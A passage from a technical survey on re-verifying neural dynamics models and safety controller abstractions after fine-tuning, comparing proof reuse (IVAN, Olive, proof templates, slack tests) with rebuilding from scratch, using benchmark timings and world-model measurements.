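The method was tested on a simulated cruise control. The state consisted of the speeds of two cars and the distance between them, and air resistance was unknown. Each round collected 80 data points, and the method recomputed a state's transitions only if the variance there had fallen by more than 0.2 since they were last computed. It stopped after six rounds with 35,017 states, 11 actions and 296,727 transitions. By then, the safe set was close to the one obtained when air resistance was known exactly.

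Recomputing only some transitions and reusing the earlier rounds of step 2 greatly reduced the execution time, although Hashimoto and colleagues show the times only in a graph. The safe set was smaller, however, because states below the threshold kept transitions that the new data could have ruled out.

Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, assume that the whole function is unknown. They do need a known Lipschitz bound L for it. If the system moves from xᵢ to yᵢ, and there is no noise, then for the same action the next state from x lies between

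yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ and yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖.

Suppose L = 1 and the data come from the original running example. In one sample, the state 0.5 moves to 0.35, so the state 0.6 must move to somewhere between 0.25 and 0.45. In another, 0.7 moves to 0.45, which gives a range from 0.35 to 0.55. Together, these put the next state from 0.6 between 0.35 and 0.45. The true value is 0.4. A further sample can narrow this range but not widen it.

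For noisy systems, the method keeps two sets of cells for each starting cell and action. The first contains every cell the system might reach, and it can only shrink. The second contains cells that the system has some chance of reaching from every point in the starting cell, and it can only grow. If the controller keeps taking the same action from the starting cell, the system will eventually visit every cell in the second set. This makes it possible to prove that a robot will eventually get through a gate, even if noise delays it.

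In the experiments, the robot had to keep returning to a goal forever while avoiding obstacles. A cell's rank here is roughly the number of goal visits the controller can guarantee from that cell. Once the rank exceeds a fixed limit, the controller can guarantee visits forever, and the cell joins the winning region. New data can only raise the ranks, so the algorithm resumes from the old ranks.

Raising every rank from zero would be slow, so Sağlam and colleagues compute the first solution with a conventional solver. They prove that the solver's intermediate results give exactly the ranks the incremental algorithm needs.

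In one experiment, the robot started with little data about the five rooms of an apartment and then collected data in one room at a time. Both methods found the same winning regions.

| Room | Updating the ranks | Solving again | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.69 s | 173.37 s | 9.3 |
| 2 | 14.86 s | 154.31 s | 10.4 |
| 3 | 11.72 s | 162.81 s | 13.9 |
| 4 | 12.79 s | 139.54 s | 10.9 |
| 5 | 15.24 s | 79.10 s | 5.2 |

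Another experiment scattered between 5 and 75 poorly sampled regions over grids of up to 45×45 cells. In 12 of the 15 cases, updating the ranks took less than half a second, while solving again took between 40 and 256 seconds. Updates took much longer in the other three cases. On a 25×25 grid, increasing the number of regions from 15 to 20 raised the update time from 0.10 to 29.31 seconds. On a 35×35 grid with 50 regions, updating took 373.48 seconds, about three times as long as solving again.

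This is probably because ranks rise in small steps. A cell that joins the winning region may have to pass through every rank up to the limit, which is more than 1,225 on a 35×35 grid. The method therefore works best when an update leaves most ranks unchanged. A developer could set a time limit and switch to the conventional solver if the update exceeds it.

These times cover only solving the graph. For a neural dynamics model, the developer would also have to compute the new successor boxes, which could take longer than solving the graph with either method.

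### Why fine-tuning is different

In both methods, the true system stays the same while knowledge about it improves. Every old bound remains true, so the algorithm can combine it with the new ones. But fine-tuning replaces the function that the graph describes, so the old boxes may not contain the new outputs.

Intersecting the old and new successor boxes would be unsound. In the running example, the successor box of cell 3 moves from [0.35, 0.475] to [0.38, 0.52]. Their intersection, [0.38, 0.475], lies inside cell 2, so a graph built from it would omit the new transition from cell 3 to itself.

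Fine-tuning can move a model's successor box in any direction and make it larger or smaller. A box that moves may reach new cells on one side and leave old ones on the other, so the update can both add and remove transitions. Training on more data does not prevent this, even if it makes the model more accurate. The two-pass repair still applies, but there is no longer a guarantee that the safe set can only grow.

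Sağlam and colleagues mention a 2024 algorithm by Sağlam, Schmuck and Tsyrempilon that uses heuristics to handle graph changes in both directions. It would suit fine-tuning better than an algorithm that relies on ranks only rising.

### Recomputing part of the graph

*Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment* (Bai, Mallik and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that can both add and remove transitions. It starts from a known model and a limit on disturbances to the system. When that limit changes in part of the state space, the algorithm recomputes only the transitions that the change might affect.

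Finding these transitions is difficult because the system moves continuously, but the graph records its state only at fixed intervals. A vehicle could enter and leave the changed region between two recorded states. The algorithm first checks the cells in the region and their neighbours. Whenever it finds a cell whose trajectories may have crossed the region, it checks that cell's neighbours too.

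In their example, a vehicle with a three-dimensional state has to cross a building. The controller starts out assuming small disturbances everywhere. The vehicle then discovers larger ones in a room and later in a corridor:

| Change | Local update of the graph | Full recomputation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger disturbances in one room | 2 s | 6 s | A narrow passage becomes unusable |
| Much larger disturbances in one corridor | 0.5 s | 6 s | The vehicle has to take the other corridor |

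These times cover the graph but not the new controller, while Sağlam and colleagues' times cover only the solution. Bai and colleagues also report significant speedups for a five-dimensional vehicle model and a twelve-dimensional quadrotor model.

A neural dynamics model maps each state directly to the next, so a cell's transitions depend only on the network's outputs for that cell. This makes the update simpler in one respect, because the algorithm does not have to look for trajectories that cross a changed region between steps. However, Bai and colleagues assume that the basic model stays fixed and that the changed region is known. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the network uses for many or all states, so the developer first needs bounds on the change to find the affected cells, which might cover most of the grid.

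When a controller is updated during operation, the system may already be in a cell that the repair has just removed from the safe set, where the new controller has no safe action. Bai and colleagues leave this problem open and assume that the system can always safely retrace its path. A developer who fine-tunes a model while a robot is running would need a similar fallback, or would have to check the robot's current cell before switching to the new controller.

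### Graphs with probabilities

When transitions have probabilities, the graph becomes a Markov decision process. The controller chooses an action in each cell, and chance determines the next cell. The best probability of reaching a goal from cell c outside the goal satisfies

p(c) = max over actions u of Σ P(d | c, u) p(d),

where the sum covers every possible next cell d, and p is 1 in the goal. A changed probability in one cell can therefore affect p for every cell that has a path to it, but for no others.

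In 2011, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu used this structure to reuse earlier results. Their method divides the graph into strongly connected components, groups of cells that can all reach one another. After an update, the verifier can keep the results for any component that has no path to a changed cell. In the running example, each cell is its own component because no two cells can each reach the other. A change in cell 3 can affect the results for cells 3 and 4 but not for cells 1 and 2.

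In *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues reuse earlier results when building the graph as well as when solving it. Their method is meant for systems that change while running, such as a computer network whose number of hosts varies. It builds the graph from a high-level description of the system. For a neural dynamics model, the corresponding step would be to recompute the affected boxes and the probability bounds, which needs different methods.

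Starting from the old probabilities can give a wrong answer, just as starting from the old set of cells that reach a goal can. Suppose the chance of staying in cell 3 could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the system otherwise moves to cell 2, which is in the goal. The worst-case probability of reaching the goal from cell 3 must then satisfy p(3) = min(1, p(3)), which is true for any value between 0 and 1. If the old value was 1, an algorithm that starts there stays at 1. The correct worst case is 0, because the system might never leave cell 3. The algorithm has to find such loops first or start from zero. Objectives that discount future rewards avoid this problem because their equations have only one solution.

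Another option is to solve the graph once for many possible values. In *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues describe building a formula for the property with the changing quantities as parameters. After an update, the verifier only has to insert the new values. The method applies to Markov chains, which have no choice of action. It suits systems with a few known parameters better than fine-tuned networks, because fine-tuning could change thousands of transition probabilities at once and add transitions that the formula does not include.

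The shape of the graph also limits how much can be reused. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (2018) reports that incremental verification works well on chains, rings and trees, where changes stay local, but loses much of its advantage when an update changes the structure of a dense graph, because the effects can spread widely. Abstractions become denser as the number of dimensions grows. In six dimensions, a successor box that overlaps two cells along each coordinate meets 64 cells, so a changed cell may have many predecessors. But the effects may stay limited if the system mostly moves in one direction, as in the running example, because cells further along cannot reach the changed cells.

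## The case for rebuilding from scratch

When an update changes much of the graph, the developer may do better to discard the old results and recompute everything. Each cell's successor box can be computed independently, so ten machines can each take a tenth of the grid, and a single graphics processor (GPU) can compute many boxes at once.

A rebuild also needs nothing from the previous build, so the developer doesn't have to store search trees or layer sets for every cell. It still works after the developer adds a layer to the network, when the old trees no longer match the architecture.

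Fresh boxes fit the new weights, so the graph contains no transitions left over from the old model. The developer can also move the grid lines. In the running example, the update to 0.56 broke one of the two proofs, and the local repair split cell 3, which made five cells. A rebuild can instead move the line between cells 3 and 4 from 0.75 to 0.7:

| Cell | States | New successor box | Leads to |
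|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | [0.1, 0.24] | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | [0.24, 0.38] | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.7 | [0.38, 0.492] | 2 |
| 4 | 0.7 to 1 | [0.492, 0.66] | 2, 3 |

Cell 4 now includes all of the old cell 4. No transition leads into it, and every path reaches cell 1 or 2 within two steps, so both proofs hold again with only four cells.

Rebuilding with a different verifier can also remove old mistakes. The slack test assumes the old successor boxes are correct, so an error in the first computation remains after every update that passes the test. Such errors do occur. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of 13 tools with at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

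### How long a fresh proof takes

The competition is the best guide to current speeds, because the organisers run all the tools on machines of equal cost. None of the tools receives an earlier proof to start from. Three of the 2026 benchmarks have few inputs and concern control or collision avoidance:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties | Tools that solved all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |
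| Cersyve, safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 12 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a controlled quadrotor | 6 | 80 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |

When the ACAS Xu properties were new, verifying them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, PyRAT usually took one to two seconds per proof, and the slowest proof took about 25 seconds. These times exclude PyRAT's startup, which took 7.5 seconds. A developer who sends thousands of cells to one running program would wait for startup only once.

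The other two benchmarks are closer to a neural dynamics model. Each Cersyve network combines a safety certificate with the system's dynamics and its controller, and the property must hold over the whole state space. The networks come in pairs, one pre-trained and one fine-tuned. α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds on each of the 12 properties, so a new proof after fine-tuning takes only seconds for these systems. In LSNC-ReLU, the dynamics are themselves a small neural network trained to imitate a quadrotor. The choice of tool matters here, because two tools solved all 80 properties and no other tool solved more than nine.

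The vehicle grid described earlier needs 6,000 queries per action. At 1.5 seconds each, these would take roughly two and a half hours on one machine, or 15 minutes on ten. The real time should be much shorter, because grid cells are usually far smaller than the regions in the aircraft properties. Even on those large regions, many proofs need no search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that never splits a problem, proved 54 of the 139 aircraft properties that hold.

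In six dimensions, however, a grid with a million cells needs 12 million queries per action. At 1.5 seconds each, these would take one machine about 208 days. Rebuilding such a graph after every update is realistic only if a single pass of bound propagation settles nearly all the cells in large batches.

Proving properties from scratch is also slow for some large networks. Ladner and colleagues included a benchmark of image classifiers because it was difficult, and the best tool solved only 38 of its 60 properties. A dynamics model that predicts images could be just as hard to verify.

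A developer who rebuilds can switch to a better verifier at any time, but a reuse method often depends on a particular one. Ugare and colleagues measured IVAN's speedups on the aircraft networks against RefineZono, a verifier from 2019. New tools can now appear quickly. For example, two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second overall.

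### When old splits cost more than they save

IVAN starts from the old search tree, so it saves time only if the old splits still help. To find out when the splits stop helping, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight in five image classifiers at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. They checked 100 properties for each network at each size of change. The table gives IVAN's average speedup over verification from scratch.

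| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Objects, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

A figure below 1 means reuse was slower, so at 0.57 it took about 1.75 times as long. With a 10% change, IVAN was slower on four of the five networks.

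Ugare and colleagues explain that after a large change, the tree for the new network no longer resembles the old one, so IVAN starts with poor splits. This can waste time in two ways. First, the old tree may be more detailed than the new proof needs. Suppose the weight in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the verifier checks whether f(x) stays below 0.5 on cell 3. The loose interval method now gives an upper bound of 0.49 for the whole cell, so one computation is enough, but a verifier that starts from the four old pieces needs four.

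Useless splits can also multiply the work that remains. Suppose the old tree has 50 leaves, none of its splits helps any more, and the new proof needs only a split on neuron 7. A verifier that starts from scratch and picks that neuron computes three bounds, one for the whole problem and one for each side of the split. A verifier that starts from the old leaves computes 50 bounds, all of them too loose, then splits neuron 7 in every leaf and computes 100 more, for a total of 150 bounds, or 50 times as many.

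Zhang and colleagues measured slowdowns of that size when they tested Olive. They removed a growing share of the weights from two object classifiers and compared the reuse methods with ordinary branch and bound:

| Weights removed | IVAN, base network | Olive (balanced), base network | IVAN, deeper network | Olive (balanced), deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.79 | 2.85 |
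| 1% | 1.73 | 2.86 | 1.78 | 3.40 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 2.71 | 1.84 | 2.85 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The methods worked about equally well up to 3%, then failed somewhere between 3% and 7%. Speedups cannot be negative, so if the average speedup of 0.02 is an ordinary mean, at most 2% of the problems were solved at least as fast with reuse as without it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the old tree gives no useful guidance once the networks differ too much. IVAN and Olive search in different orders but have identical averages at 7% and 12%, possibly because many of their runs reached the 1,000-second limit. If so, the true slowdowns could be even larger.

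The share of weights removed is a poor measure of how much a network has changed. On two classifiers of digits, IVAN still achieved speedups of 2.31 and 2.92 after 12% of the weights were removed, and Olive did much better. A developer therefore can't take a safe limit from one network and apply it to another. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to test similarity systematically.

These results may also not carry over to fine-tuning. Ugare and colleagues say that even a 2% change to every weight alters a network more than practical updates do, because those often affect only certain layers. But random changes partly cancel out. If a neuron adds up 256 inputs of similar size, random changes to its weights typically shift the sum by about 16 times the effect of one change. Training can push all the weights in the same direction, which shifts the sum by 256 times that effect. A smaller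 trained update might therefore disturb the old tree as much as a larger random one.

### Comparisons that ran without a GPU

Olive's tests also compared reuse with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. On 15 updated networks, α,β-CROWN was 0.98 to 2.28 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, while IVAN was 1.59 to 3.59 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that reuse beats even an advanced verifier that starts from scratch.

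However, the machine they describe had 60 virtual processors and no GPU. α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs and had one in the competition, so the tests don't show that IVAN would beat α,β-CROWN running on a GPU. Even without one, α,β-CROWN was faster than IVAN on one of the 15 networks. If a GPU made it 3.4 times as fast, it would match or beat IVAN's average on all of them. Olive would still be faster where its speedups were largest (up to 36 times), but those speedups came from properties that the new network violated.

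A GPU could also help reuse. A search tree with 285 nodes has at least nine levels, and a verifier that starts from scratch must finish each level before it can determine which parts to split next. It therefore needs at least nine rounds of computation, however many bounds it can compute at once. A verifier that reuses the old tree can compute bounds for all 143 leaves in one round. No study seems to have compared the two approaches on a GPU.

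For the small problems typical of a grid, the GPU may not matter much. In the competition, the tool nnenum ran on ordinary processors and proved many of the easier aircraft properties in less than 0.3 seconds, often faster than any tool with a GPU. It fell behind on harder ones, for example taking 61.5 seconds to prove a property that α,β-CROWN proved in 2.26. The missing GPU therefore matters more for comparisons on large image classifiers, such as Olive's, than it would for a grid of small cells.

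### Why templates often fail to match

Templates let the verifier skip the remaining layers when a query's ranges fit inside a stored set, but they can also take more computation than they save. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies how often queries match a template and why the rate varies so much.

Their explanation is based on stable neurons, which are always on or always off for a given query. If a query's ranges lie inside a template, every neuron that is unstable for the query is also unstable for the template. A template that covers many queries therefore has all their unstable neurons. Each one needs an approximation, and too many approximations make the template too loose to prove the property.

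Das and colleagues measure this by the share of jointly stable neurons, which are the neurons in a layer that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each of three queries makes a separate pair of them unstable. In each query, 80% of the neurons are stable. But only four neurons are stable in all three queries, so the share of jointly stable neurons at p = 1 is 40%. A single template for all three would have to treat the other six neurons as unstable.

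The experiments covered 12 image classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons each, using 100 images per network and up to 1,024 queries per image. The first layer usually had few neurons that were stable across most queries, and templates there rarely matched. Later layers had more of these neurons, and their templates matched more often. The match rate also depended heavily on the training method. On digit images, a second-layer template matched about 80% of queries for one method and fewer than 60% for another.

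Templates can fail to match even when many neurons are jointly stable, because the neurons' ranges can have the same signs and still differ too much to fit inside one template. Two of the object classifiers had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers, but templates matched few queries.

A high match rate is worth little if the template comes late in the network. Das and colleagues derive the speedup over verification without templates as

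S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the number of layers, and the templates come after layer k.
- ρ is the match rate, the share of queries that fit inside a template.
- m is the number of templates, and r is the number of queries.
- λ is the time to build one template, divided by the time for one full query.
- η is the time to compare a query with one template.
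- ν is the time to process one layer, which the formula assumes is the same for every layer.

The second and third terms are the overheads for building and comparing templates. The last term is the work saved.

In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2, a match skips five layers. With overheads of 0.08 for building and 0.02 for comparing, the speedup is 1/(1.1 − 0.5 × 5/7), or about 1.35, if half the queries match. If only 10% match, it is about 0.97, so the template slows verification down slightly. The break-even match rate is 0.1 × 7/5, or 14%. With the template after layer 5, a match skips only two layers, so the break-even rate rises to 35%, and the speedup is only 1.23 even if every query matches.

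The break-even match rate also depends on the number of queries. If the building overhead is 0.08 with 1,000 queries, it falls to about 0.001 with 75,000, and the break-even rate after layer 2 drops to 3%. With only 100 queries, the overhead rises to 0.8, and the template cannot save time at any match rate.

### Sampling before choosing

These results support a reply from those who favour reuse, which is that a developer can find out cheaply whether reuse will help. Das and colleagues built a tool called FastCert that does this for templates. For each image, it proceeds as follows:

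1. Build one, two or four templates at each layer where they could save time.
2. Test them on 200 sampled queries and estimate the match rate.
3. Keep the templates at the layers where the estimate exceeds the break-even rate. If there are none, verify without templates.

The experiments compared FastCert with an earlier policy that always puts one template at each of two fixed layers. They covered 48 combinations of network, verifier and query-generation method, with 750,000 queries in each. FastCert's match rates ranged from 0% to almost 99%. It was faster than the fixed policy in 46 combinations, equally fast in one and slightly slower in one, with a mean speedup of 1.13×.

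That figure compares two ways of using templates. Relative to using no templates, FastCert ran at 0.96 to 2.10 times the speed, and the fixed policy at 0.86 to 1.91 times. Where templates were useless, the fixed policy slowed verification by 10.1% on average. Sampling let FastCert avoid most of that loss, reducing the average slowdown to 1.6%.

The study concerns many queries about one image on one network whose weights never change, so it applies to retraining only by analogy. Proving each template again after an update would add to the overhead.

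A similar calculation works for the slack test. Suppose the test takes a fraction t of the time needed for a new successor box, and a share q of the cells passes. The developer tests every cell and recomputes those that fail, so the speedup over a full rebuild is

1/(t + 1 − q),

and the test saves time only if q is greater than t. An earlier rough estimate was that 53% of cells would pass in three dimensions and 28% in six, for a change bound of one tenth of a cell's width. If t is 0.05, the speedups would be 1.9 and 1.3.

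A developer could estimate q and t from a random sample of cells after each update. With 200 cells, the estimated pass rate is within about seven percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence. Sampling that many takes almost no time on a grid of a million cells. On a grid of 1,000, the sample covers a fifth of the cells, but little of the work is wasted because the developer can use the new boxes computed for it in the new graph.

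Search trees need more care, because a few hard cells can take most of the time. If 1% of the cells are hard, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing them all. The sizes of the old trees are a better guide to which cells are hard. The developer can recompute the cells that needed no splits before, and separately sample the cells with large trees to see whether IVAN still helps.

The verifier can also decide for each cell whether to reuse the old proof or start afresh. For example, it could begin with the old tree and switch to a fresh proof once it has computed as many bounds as the old proof took. If the fresh proof is about as long as the old one, the worst case is then roughly twice the work of starting from scratch, far less than the fiftyfold slowdown in Olive's tests. No study seems to have tried this on a transition graph.

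A misleading sample can waste time but cannot make the new graph unsound, as long as every method the developer chooses from is sound for the new weights.

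## Whether updates to real dynamics models are small and local

A sample of cells can show whether reuse will help after one update, but whether reuse is generally a good strategy depends on how far updates usually move the predictions, and in how many cells. The best recent measurements come from world models, which are neural dynamics models that often predict in a compressed, or latent, space. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent state, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the next latent state.

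### How far the weights move

Papers on dynamics models rarely report how far the weights move, but the training settings allow an estimate. AdaJEPA, the method of Wang and colleagues, restarts the Adam optimizer for each of its one-step updates. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the learning rate, which is 0.0005 for AdaJEPA's predictor. The largest change per update in Wei and Liu's motion predictor was about the same. If an AdaJEPA weight kept moving in one direction, ranges like Wei and Liu's would cover only about five of the twenty updates possible in an episode.

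The earlier last-layer example, with 384 weights, allowed a total change of norm 0.02. If every weight moves by 0.0005, the change has norm 0.0005 × √384, or about 0.0098. Two such updates in the same direction would fit within the limit, but a third would exceed it.

Direct measurements are easier to find for language models. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) divides the norm of the update by the norm of the original weights. In one comparison, this ratio was 0.83% for supervised fine-tuning and 0.05% for distillation, in which a model generates outputs and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. Both figures are below the 2% random change at which IVAN still saved time, although a trained change can disturb a network more than a random one of the same size.

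Some language-model updates are also sparse. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that at least 68.5% of the parameters stayed the same after reinforcement learning. This probably doesn't carry over to dynamics models, which usually learn to predict observed next states, much as in supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning often left only 5% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Sparsity also depends on the number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99% of weights stay the same in a single reinforcement-learning step, largely because the 16-bit format rounds small changes away. A model stored in 32 bits would keep many of these small changes.

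### How far the predictions move

*JEPA-TTT* gives prediction errors before and after 500 episodes of training under changed dynamics. The errors imply a minimum for how far the predictions moved. If the old prediction was 5 units from the truth and the new one is 2 units away, the prediction moved by at least 3. The same rule applies to root-mean-square errors, so the square root of the old error minus the square root of the new one gives the least average movement per latent coordinate:

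| Task and change | Squared error before | Squared error after | Least movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, commands rotated | 1.825 | 0.200 | 0.90 |
| Block pushing, contacts rotated | 0.321 | 0.178 | 0.15 |
| Two rooms, wave pattern | 1.745 | 0.187 | 0.89 |
| Two rooms, grid pattern | 1.485 | 0.022 | 1.07 |
| Two-joint arm, first change | 2.120 | 0.489 | 0.76 |
| Two-joint arm, second change | 2.003 | 0.355 | 0.82 |
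| Robot arm, mixed commands | 2.104 | 0.248 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm, delayed commands | 2.105 | 0.107 | 1.12 |

These movements are large. Training pushes each latent coordinate towards a standard deviation of 1, so dividing the range from −2 to 2 into ten intervals would give cells 0.4 wide. Slack cannot exceed the cell width, and the average movement was more than 0.4 in seven of the eight cases.

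However, the changes to the dynamics were severe, such as rotating every command by 90 degrees. The errors also cover predictions up to five model steps ahead, over which small differences can build up, while a transition graph needs only one-step predictions. A grid would also be impossible to build for these models, because splitting each of the 192 latent coordinates into just two intervals would give about 6 × 10⁵⁷ cells.

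When the dynamics stayed the same, 500 episodes of further training had little effect on planning. The average best score was 0.691, compared with 0.679 for the original model. This suggests that retraining changes predictions less when the dynamics stay the same, but *JEPA-TTT* does not report prediction errors for that case.

In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the smaller updates that AdaJEPA makes within an episode, using a block-pushing task called PushObj. At each replanning step, they tried nine actions from the same simulator state and compared the predictions with the true outcomes. They split the error into an offset (the average error over the nine actions) and a remainder that depends on the action.

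AdaJEPA reduced the squared size of the offset to 49% of its original value for a block shape seen in training and to 46% for an unseen one. The predictions must therefore have moved by at least about 0.3 times the offset's original size. The part that depends on the action hardly changed. When Niu and colleagues changed the original model only by adding the shift shared by all actions, they recovered 91% of the improvement in planning.

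In an abstraction, an update like this would move the successor boxes for all actions from a cell in roughly the same direction. A change bound that includes direction would be much tighter than one that allows movement in any direction. The developer would still have to prove that the bound holds for all actions, because only nine were sampled.

Low-rank adapters do not guarantee small changes either. An adapter keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds sBA to it, where B and A are thin matrices and s is a scaling factor (*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, 2026). This limits the rank of the change but not its size. For example, adding 0.01 to every weight in a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs is a rank-one change, but it raises every output by 0.64 when every input is 1. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) shows that low-rank updates grow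 more slowly than full ones, but they can still become large with enough training.

Niu and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter with 470,784 parameters, about a seventh of the 3.3 million that AdaJEPA changes in the last block and final normalisation layer of the predictor. After 100 episodes, the adapter had reduced the squared offset for the unseen shape to 0.42 of its original value. By the same calculation as before, it moved the predictions by at least 0.35 times the original offset, which is about the same as the minimum for AdaJEPA.

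### Why small weight changes can have large effects

On *JEPA-TTT*'s three shorter tasks, training made roughly 250 updates with a learning rate of 0.00005. Adam rarely changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update, so most weights should have changed by at most about 0.0125. Yet the predictions changed by at least 0.76. Small weight changes can add up when they point the same way. For example, if a neuron has 2,048 inputs, all equal to 0.1, raising each weight by 0.0125 raises its total input by 2.56.

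The reverse can also happen. The neuron in the running example computes max(0, 0.5x + 0.1) and has an outgoing weight of 1. Doubling the weight and bias and halving the outgoing weight gives

0.5 × max(0, x + 0.2),

which is the same function. Every parameter has moved by at least 0.1, so the new weights are far outside the certified region with a margin of 0.014, but every successor box is the same. Training in small steps is unlikely to produce this exact change. Still, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how much of the graph survives, and a developer should measure the outputs as well.

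### Which cells an update affects

All cells share the same weights, so changing one weight could affect any transition, but in a ReLU network some changes have no effect in some cells. A ReLU neuron with input z passes v × max(0, z) to a neuron in the next layer, where v is the outgoing weight. If z is at most 0 for every state in a cell, the neuron is off throughout that cell and passes on 0, whatever v is. Changing its incoming weights has no effect there either, as long as z stays at or below 0. If every changed weight enters or leaves a neuron that is off throughout the cell both before and after the update, the old and new networks have identical outputs there, and the change bound is zero.

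Suppose the running example has a second neuron:

f(x) = max(0, 0.5x + 0.1) + v × max(0, x − 0.6)

At first v is 0, so the original graph applies. Fine-tuning then raises v to 0.2.

| Cell | Input of the second neuron | Largest change in output | New successor box | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 to −0.35 | 0 | [0.1, 0.225] | 1 |
| 2 | −0.35 to −0.1 | 0 | [0.225, 0.35] | 1, 2 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.15 | 0.03 | [0.35, 0.505] | 2, 3 |
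| 4 | 0.15 to 0.4 | 0.08 | [0.505, 0.68] | 3 |

The developer can keep cells 1 and 2 without computing new boxes. This requires the neuron to be off in both networks. If fine-tuning also changed the 0.6 to 0.45, the neuron would switch on for states between 0.45 and 0.5, and some outputs in cell 2 would rise by up to 0.01.

In a deeper network, the verifier can check this layer by layer. As long as the outputs of the earlier layers are unchanged on a cell, their stored ranges remain valid, and the verifier must recompute ranges only for neurons whose incoming weights have changed.

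The exception is useful only if few neurons change. If each changed neuron independently had a 50% chance of being off throughout a cell, ten changed neurons would all be off in only about one cell in a thousand. Collecting data from one small region can keep some neurons from changing, because neurons that are off for all the data get no gradient. But the neurons that do change may also be on in distant cells.

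The exception also fails for AdaJEPA's predictor, a transformer with a final normalisation layer. AdaJEPA updates that layer's gain and bias, which affect every prediction.

The PushObj results suggest that these updates spread beyond the states they were trained on. Niu and colleagues built a variant of AdaJEPA that takes five steps at each replanning point, and carried its final weights from one episode into the next. Two episodes rarely visit similar states, so a local update would have left most predictions in the next episode unchanged, but the squared offset rose to between 1.26 and 1.51 times that of the original model. The old correction was almost at right angles to the correction required in the new episode, so it mostly added error, roughly 0.5 to 0.7 times the size of the original offset.

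Updates may not stay in the last layers either. In Wei and Liu's motion predictor, the early layers usually changed most, and they caused most of the looseness in the interval network. This weakens the case for methods that work best when only the last layer changes. A developer can freeze the early layers, but some models then adapt less well. On unseen mazes, Wang and colleagues got better planning by adapting earlier layers of their predictor than by adapting the last ones.

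*Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) freezes the encoders and the predictor and trains only small added blocks. Stored bounds would remain valid for the frozen layers before the first added block.

### When updates accumulate

Cell 3 of the running example has a slack of 0.025. If each update changes the outputs by at most 0.004, the summed bound is 0.024 after six updates and 0.028 after seven. The developer can therefore keep the cell's transitions for six updates.

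Comparing the latest model directly with the last verified one may allow more updates, because some changes cancel out. If the outputs alternately rise and fall by 0.004, they stay within 0.004 of the verified model's outputs. If each change is equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance after n updates is 0.004 × √n, which reaches 0.025 after about 39 updates. If every update moves the outputs in the same direction, direct comparison allows no more updates. In every case, the developer would still have to prove the bound for the actual weights.

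In PushObj, the offset changed slowly within an episode. The cosine between offsets was 0.87 to 0.89 one replanning step apart, where 1 means the same direction, and about 0.56 twelve steps apart. Once the model has corrected most of the offset, later updates mainly have to follow its drift, so the total movement probably levels off. A direct comparison should then give a much smaller bound than the sum, though nobody seems to have tested this.

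Changes can keep building up across episodes. When Niu and colleagues never reset their variant, its success rate was 10 to 12 percentage points lower than when they reset it after every episode. In a test with longer episodes, the gap grew from 10.7 to 18.0 to 24.0 points over three successive groups of 50 episodes.

Resetting also makes verification easier because each episode starts from the original model, for which the graph is sound, so the developer has to cover only the updates made in one episode. But resetting discards useful learning when the world has changed permanently. In *JEPA-TTT*'s tests, where the new dynamics persisted, keeping the updates raised the average best score from 0.289 to 0.729. A developer in that situation would eventually have to verify the new model.

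A certified weight region removes the need to sum bounds across updates, because the guarantee depends only on whether the current weights are in the region. If separate proofs give separate regions, the developer can keep the weights in the intersection of those regions, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose for a sequence of tasks.

### When retraining changes what a cell means

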